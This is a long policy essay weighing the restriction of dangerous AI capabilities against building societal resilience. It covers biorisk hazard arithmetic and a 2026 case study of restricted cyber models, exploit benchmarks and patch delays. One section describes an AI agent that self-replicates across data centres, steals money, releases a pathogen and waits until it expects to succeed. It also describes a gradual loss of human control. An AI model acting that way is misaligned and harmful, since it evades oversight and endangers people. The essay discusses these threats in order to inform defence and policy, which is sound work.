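Bostrom describes what the most intensive policing might look like. Everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI would monitor the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, the total would be under 1% of world output.

False alarms would be another drawback. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 innocent people each year, that would be about 80,000 people a year, or ten for each of the 8,000 in the example.

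The system would have to cover every country, since a group could work from any state that refused to join. It would also have to exist before the danger appeared, because there might be only hours or days of warning. A government could build it and leave it switched off, but a later government could switch it on for its own purposes. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of it.

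The paper leaves open whether the protection would be worth the danger. Suppose such control cut the hazard rate from 1% to 0.1% a year but created a yearly chance of more than 0.9% of a lasting tyranny. If a tyranny was as bad as the catastrophe, society would be worse off.

Milder restrictions can also concentrate power. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos model leave control of AI with a few powerful companies and reduce transparency and competition.

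Toner said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many people who worry about AI disasters like the idea of few developers, because a small number can coordinate and are easier to regulate. Toner sees the logic but points out that small, very powerful groups have usually been bad for everybody else. Anyone who wants to concentrate access should therefore say how power will spread out again. Toner doesn't think giving everyone everything is the answer either, and admits to not knowing how to find the middle ground.

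Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a monopoly. They want several responsible states to have advanced AI, and they prefer mandatory testing and legal liability to licensing every developer. They suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power that only that person could use or rent out. But they would also like chips to need regular authorisation to keep working, which weakens this protection because whoever grants the authorisation could switch off the citizens' shares too.

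### Resilience first

In a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against what they call extraordinary government intervention. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products.

They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order against releasing a model would do all three. They accept that precaution is sometimes right, but want a stronger justification when a less restrictive measure could reduce the same risk.

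They also doubt that restriction can last. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. In 2019, Bostrom counted only nine states with nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is believed to have ever had one.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why AI is different:

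- AI has uses in almost every industry, while nuclear technology has few uses beyond weapons and power.
- No input to AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, rivals can learn to make them and better algorithms reduce the number needed.
- Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

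The last difference matters less for terrorism. A group that wants to make one pathogen may need only a sufficiently skilled model, and a better one may add little. The lack of a scarce input is a more serious problem, because the nuclear regime works like an export cartel, and a cartel needs something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that chips, unlike uranium, can transmit their location and stop working if someone moves them. They think manufacturers could add these features by updating a chip's built-in software, without redesigning the chip, though they don't expect perfect security.

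The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium, and favors securing and monitoring the services through which people use AI. That is still restriction as defined here, and it wouldn't affect people who run a model themselves. The Arms Control Association article suggests taxing AI products more the more tests show they could help with weapons of mass destruction. A tax would leave developers free to choose, but it would work only in countries that agreed to collect it.

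Kapoor and Narayanan expect a government that insists on lasting restriction to need ever more power. If chip controls failed, it would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable models on companies' own servers, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would need the same powers for the next dangerous technology. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

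Hendrycks and colleagues would set the limit for open weights at expert virology. Sophie's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) sets out four levels of American action against the biological risk from open-weight models. All but the last would apply only if the government found the risk unacceptable, for instance after standard tests of the models. A limit tied to tests is much less open-ended than a general power over AI, though it doesn't make enforcement cheaper.

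Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example of a needless restriction is encryption. The American government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed most of the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But encryption cannot kill millions of people by itself, so its history is a weak guide to what governments should do about pathogens.

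Kapoor and Narayanan's example from cybersecurity is closer. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it fails, have been better than people at finding some flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes went badly at first, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

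A practical objection to resilience is that governments are bad at building it. Resilience takes laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a restriction may take only a president's order. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this is why restriction appeals to politicians. They reply that better lawmaking would help with every later technology, and that a country relying on restriction alone would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models. Both points are sound, but neither is a reason to expect the defences to be ready on time.

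### A fast biological threat

Biology is the hardest test for putting resilience first. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on each of these without controlling AI. They recommend screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps.

Suppose ten groups a year try to start a pandemic. Each has a 10% chance of getting the material past screening, a 10% chance of making the pathogen work, a 50% chance of avoiding the police until release and a 20% chance that the outbreak outruns the response. Together these give each attempt a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so ten attempts a year produce a hazard rate of 1% a year.

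If a new model raises the chance of making the pathogen work to 80%, the hazard rate becomes 8% a year. Defenders could bring it back to 1% by improving screening so that only 1.25% of attackers get past it. If that takes five years and the model is available throughout, the chance of a pandemic in those years is 33%. If the model becomes available after two years and the screening is finished on schedule, the chance is 23%. Without the model, it would be about 5%. The figures are invented, but they show how much harm can occur while a good defence is being built.

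Screening also depends on a physical bottleneck, which Kapoor and Narayanan say AI lacks. Screening works because most people can't make long pieces of DNA at home. Bostrom recommends keeping it that way by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. The resilience position therefore still needs strict controls, although on a much smaller industry than AI.

Restricting chatbots would also leave biological design tools publicly available. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that designing a dangerous new organism takes these specialised tools, and that most of them are open-source and have no safeguards. A general AI model could soon operate them for a user who has never learned how, though limits on general models could slow this down.

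The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that several laboratories added limits to their models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, at least against cyberattacks. Their essay understates the case for such a delay against biological threats that defenders need years to prepare for.

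### Restriction as a delay

Toner accepts most of the argument for nonproliferation, including that some people will attempt massively harmful attacks and that society is not ready for them. Toner rejects only the conclusion that lasting restriction is the way to stop these attacks, because the restrictions would have to become more invasive every year as the capability got cheaper. Toner argues that governments should instead use the adaptation buffer to prepare.

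The two ways to lengthen the buffer are to delay wide access, for example by keeping new frontier models private for a while, and to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders can start before those capabilities appear. If open-weight models match a new skill six months after it first appears, defenders have six months. If tests show a year beforehand that the skill is coming, they have eighteen months, without anyone withholding a model for longer.

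AI companies have begun trials to measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Toner judged in 2025 that models that help novices make known pathogens were already clearly foreseeable, and that defenders should start work at once. Toner sketches some possible measures but does not offer them as expert recommendations. They include training for infrastructure companies, plans for recovering from a large cyberattack, and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

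A forecast helps only if people act on it. Bostrom doubts that governments will take strong preventive action against a danger that hasn't yet produced clear evidence, such as a smaller disaster. Delays can also be wasted. The Stimson Center complains that the American government and industry leaders put resources into restricting access while underfunding long-term defences. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) adds that most decision-makers outside the few with the strongest models lack the data and tools to prepare. A delay that shuts them out may leave many countries no better prepared than before.

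Toner also admits that very fast progress could defeat the strategy. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. A new technique could also suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner still argues that using whatever time there is would be better than restricting access. The earlier calculations give this some support, because fast progress also weakens restrictions. When costs fall 13-fold a year, a measure that makes access 100 times more expensive delays it by less than two years.

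The positions moved closer together in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan called a rumoured executive order on testing models before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports that an order signed on 2 June told American agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a secret process for testing their cyber abilities. Such a review could lengthen the buffer in both of the ways Toner describes, by warning defenders earlier and by giving developers a reason to wait.

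Hendrycks and colleagues had already described restriction as a way to gain time. Toner finds that other supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, often turn out to want only a year or two of delay.

### The assumption that matters most

These positions still differ mainly on how low defenders can push an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each holder makes one attempt in a thousand years on average, and a society will accept a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The table shows how many holders the society can have, and how soon growth from 100 holders would pass that number.

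| Lowest success chance defenders can reach | Most holders the society can accept | Years to pass it at 13-fold growth | Years to pass it at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If defences can reach one in a million and at most a million people could ever hold the capability, the society never needs lasting restriction, though it may need a delay if its defences would take longer to build than the times in the first row. If defences can do no better than one in 100, the society must keep the number of holders at 100 however well it prepares. Bostrom's scenarios are of this second kind.

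Whether a society can keep the number that low depends on how fast costs fall and how expensive enforcement is. If costs fell 13-fold a year, a government would have to make access about 2,200 times as expensive as it would otherwise be to hold the number at 100 for three years. If costs halved each year, it would have to make access only eight times as expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan think that such enforcement would fail or restrict freedom too much. They may well be right, but if enforcement fails and attacks are still likely to succeed against the best achievable defences, none of these policies keeps the risk low.

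Nobody has measured how far hardening can lower the chance that a catastrophic attack succeeds. The record in cybersecurity suggests that defenders can do well if someone maintains the software and do badly otherwise. There is much less evidence about engineered pathogens, which is one reason people who worry mostly about biology tend to favour stricter limits.

### When an AI acts on its own

Toner's argument covers people who misuse AI. It explicitly excludes the danger that an AI system escapes human control, because societies have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than people.

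Hardening would still help to some extent, because its defences work whether or not a person is behind an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine someone telling a capable AI agent to survive and spread. The agent steals money through cyberattacks, copies itself to data centres around the world and uses hacked robots to release a pathogen. Patched software would make the thefts and copying harder, and screening DNA orders could keep the agent from obtaining the pathogen.

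But these defences are less reliable against an AI than against a criminal. A company may already have given the AI its passwords, so it wouldn't need to break in. Thousands of copies could act at the same moment and overwhelm the people who respond to attacks. There may be few failed attempts to warn defenders, because a capable system could wait until it expected to succeed. The AI would also keep improving, whereas the calculations above assume a fixed level of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slower loss of control with no attack to stop, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI until they can't take them back.

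Keeping the public away from a model does little if the danger comes from a system inside its developer's own data centre, since even a single holder may be enough to cause harm. In April 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology urged policymakers to treat Mythos Preview as a question of losing control of AI rather than of misuse. On that view, what a developer does with its own strongest model matters at least as much as who else can use it.

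Chip controls are more promising here than against terrorists. Training the most advanced models may require hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, which are far harder to hide than eight chips in a basement. Toner therefore supports some of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, if governments use them to limit how many groups can build frontier systems or to verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

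## A test in 2026: restricted cyber models and the open-weight models that caught up

Supporters and critics of restriction disagree about how long it can hold a capability back and how much defenders can do in that time. In 2026, hacking skills spread from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3, which gave both sides some evidence.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to the defenders in Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws in the following months.

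Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in turning a flaw into a working attack, known as an exploit. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, to exploit flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs websites' scripts. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the equivalent part of Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing with 21 of them, according to Anthropic. Only one other model did this, with two flaws and the help of private software built around it.

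Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5, which the public could use with safeguards, was about three months ahead.

Open-weight models seemed to be some way behind. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

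Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than two months later, on 14 August. According to Z.ai's model card, it has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Its scores on exploit tests more than doubled. Z.ai wrote that this ability had developed faster than it expected, although the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks, as Axios reported.

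This is a problem for restrictions based on compute. A regulator looking for a huge new training run might well have missed GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had already finished the most compute-intensive part of the training. GLM-5.2's weights had also been public since June, so in principle another group could have given that model similar training.

For two weeks, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3. On 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model.

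CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September and Anthropic's on 29 September. CAISI rated the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. In Anthropic's tests, it produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

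GLM-5.3 did less well when it had to carry out a whole attack. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the leading models still did better.

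### Faster searches and slow repairs

Defenders found flaws quickly during those 143 days. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June. Epoch AI's count of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 well-known organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that the leading models had done a year's worth of its penetration testing in under three weeks.

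Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of cURL had already checked their code with several AI tools when they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Mythos Preview probably helped more with sorting the results. It could often prove that a flaw was real by building an attack, so people didn't have to check as many false alarms. It also helped with flaws that other tools tend to miss. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes flaws in the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. Fuzzers rarely find these flaws, and AI covered the sandbox much more thoroughly.

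Repairs were far slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the reported flaws were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because a repair is counted only after somebody notices it and updates the ledger. The two counts also add up to only about half of the partners' 10,000 flaws, so we can't tell from them how many of the 10,000 still need a fix.

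To show the effect of slow repairs, the table estimates what share of the flaws a typical organisation would have patched before anyone could download GLM-5.3. It assumes that the partners found flaws at a steady rate from 7 April to 28 August, and that the organisation took 43 days to install each fix, the median in Verizon's study.

| Time maintainers take to publish a fix | Share patched by 28 August |
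|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 30 days | 49% |
| 60 days | 28% |
| 90 days | 7% |

If maintainers published each fix a month sooner, or if the restriction lasted a month longer, the organisation would patch the same number of extra flaws before the weights come out. Earlier fixes would also keep helping after the restriction ends.

Publishing a fix creates a danger because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. It built another eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft keeps that source code private. People who haven't installed a fix are therefore in more danger than they used to be.

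The slow steps are writing fixes and installing them on people's machines. If defenders speed up only the search for vulnerabilities, maintainers get a longer queue of bugs to fix, and each fix they publish gives attackers another clue about how to break into machines that haven't been updated.

VulnCheck's wider figures show that attackers have kept pace. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by the middle of the month. VulnCheck credits most of the rise to AI and finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. That is about 1,400 exploited flaws, up from fewer than 700 the year before. If only defenders had benefited from AI, the share should have fallen as the total grew. The share may still rise, since attackers have had little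 time to use the newest flaws.

### The same model against two browsers

An experiment in October tested how much an attacker's costs depend on the target. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unskilled hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public on the day of that version's release. The model succeeded if opening a web page was enough to let the attacker copy a file from the visitor's computer.

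GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attack took 12 hours. None of the companies that ran the model for the researchers blocked the work.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 per version, partly because the researchers had to build a realistic test environment cut off from the internet. A criminal starting from nothing would probably pay something in between for the first attack, while anyone who obtained the finished set-up would pay only the running costs.

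The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none worked. Assuming each $1,000 paid for one independent attempt, a hundred failures in a row would be less than 5% likely if each attempt had a 3% chance of success. This suggests that a successful attack on Chrome costs more than $33,000 on average, over thirty times as much as one on Firefox.

That estimate is generous to Chrome, because a hundred attempts that share one mistake are closer to one attempt than to a hundred independent ones. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The experiment also doesn't show which of Chrome's defences made the difference. Still, the attacker and the model were the same in both cases and the budgets were similar, yet a sum that would have paid for about a hundred successful runs against Firefox produced none against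 Chrome.

Another result makes Chrome look much easier to attack. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reports that Anthropic got a lighter version of GLM-5.3 to build a reliable Chrome attack for $20.40. The two results may not conflict, because in tests such as ExploitBench the model gets a description of a known flaw and attacks one component, which is far easier than getting past every defence in the current version of Chrome.

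The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a separate flaw that nobody had made public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which released a fix on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder for everyone, including people who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, where customer checks don't apply.

Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. If a fix can enter the public code at any point in a weekly cycle, it waits three and a half days on average before users get it. About 70% of fixes would wait longer than the 48 hours GLM-5.3 had, and over 90% would wait longer than its fastest attack took. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, as well as releasing them faster.

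### Would an open release in April have been a disaster?

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collected some of the earlier warnings about wide access to such a model. On 10 April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview. Anthropic warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software.

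Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagreed. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he argued that little seemed to have changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He would have expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden jump in risk.

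Later that month, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to talk about "Black October". Some of the flaws were in GitLab, a service where programmers store and review code. Companies that help the victims of cyberattacks struggled to keep up. Then the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers had apparently stolen billions of dollars. A loss of that size would exceed the billion-dollar threshold in the California and New York laws, but Lambert gives no evidence that it involved AI and notes that such exchanges have a long history of thefts.

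On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the earlier article but was nervous about it, and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected the software industry to go through an expensive and difficult change in how it works, and wrote that some of the people who had warned about a new era of instability deserved more credit. So far the trouble had mostly affected companies that run large digital services, rather than power or water supplies.

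The quiet weeks before 6 October were weak evidence for either side. If wide access to GLM-5.3 caused an average of one catastrophe a year, there would be a 90% chance of none in the first 39 days. At ten a year, the chance would still be 34%. Victims also need time to notice an attack. In half of Mandiant's espionage cases from 2025, attackers stayed hidden for at least 122 days. If spies who broke in on the day the weights came out stay hidden as long, half of them will still be undetected on 28 December.

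The claim about April is even harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if everyone had got Mythos Preview then. Defenders had twenty weeks of warning and repairs before people could download GLM-5.3. If those repairs prevented a disaster, a quiet September is little evidence of what an open release in April would have done.

But maintainers seem to have repaired only a small share of the reported flaws. Glasswing could have prevented a disaster with so few repairs only if its partners fixed the most dangerous flaws first, perhaps in their own products, where the public ledger may not show it. Otherwise the low number of repairs supports Lambert, because it means defenses were not much better in late August than in April.

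Some sceptics doubt that the restriction withheld much from attackers. Researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The security startup AISLE found that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

AISLE sells a competing service, and recognising a flaw is much easier once somebody has picked out the right code. AISLE's result also concerns finding flaws, while Mythos Preview's lead was mainly in exploiting them. Open-weight models did not come close to matching its ability to exploit flaws until August. Still, the result suggests that defenders could have started much of the search earlier, with models they already had.

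Lambert had also argued in April that high costs would keep most people from using such a model. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* roughly estimated that a model like Mythos Preview would have 8 trillion parameters, need about a hundred advanced chips, and cost around $10,000 a day to run. Lambert expected open-weight models to take six to eighteen months to match a closed model.

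GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than that and has 320 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of Lambert's estimate. It can run on two advanced chips, which would cost roughly $200 a day at the price per chip in Lambert's example. Cost is therefore a much weaker barrier than Lambert expected. If the world really is more or less fine, it is because attackers still have to do a lot after they have an exploit. With the Firefox attack, for example, they would have to get people to visit their web page.

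Open release also helps defenders whom Glasswing left out. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access and wanted small security teams and volunteer developers to have strong tools too. Z.ai used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Small teams may well benefit from such searches, but each flaw they find adds to the repair backlog, and attackers can run the same searches.

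Even a clear result on the cyber models would be weak evidence about biology. Lambert trusts people to cope and patch problems as they appear. That is a reasonable hope for software, because a company can send a fix to 200 million Firefox users over the internet. But a COVID-19 vaccine took most of a year to develop, and health workers then had to give it to people one at a time. Software companies can also learn from a year of rising but survivable cyberattacks, whereas the first successful release of an engineered pathogen could kill millions.

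### The next restricted model

OpenAI introduced a stronger restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm flaws while staying within the limits researchers set.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber's cyber abilities Critical, the top level of its risk scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was rated High, one level lower. GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 working attacks on Linux flaws, compared with 166 by GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools.

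GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, even though Mozilla had been searching the browser since the spring with Mythos Preview, a strong but less capable model. Firefox was evidently not yet at the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where defenders have found nearly every flaw. cURL may be closer to that point, though GPT-6 Cyber might find flaws there that Mythos Preview missed.

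Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. Linux fixes will probably take longer to reach users, because Linux runs on servers, phones and routers, and many manufacturers have to adapt each fix to their own devices before the owners can install it.

If open-weight developers match GPT-6 Cyber after the six to seven months that Barry measured for GLM-5.3, defenders have until May or June 2027. If it takes 143 days, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, they have until 28 March. A typical organisation takes 43 days to install a fix, so maintainers would have to publish it by 13 February to meet the March deadline.
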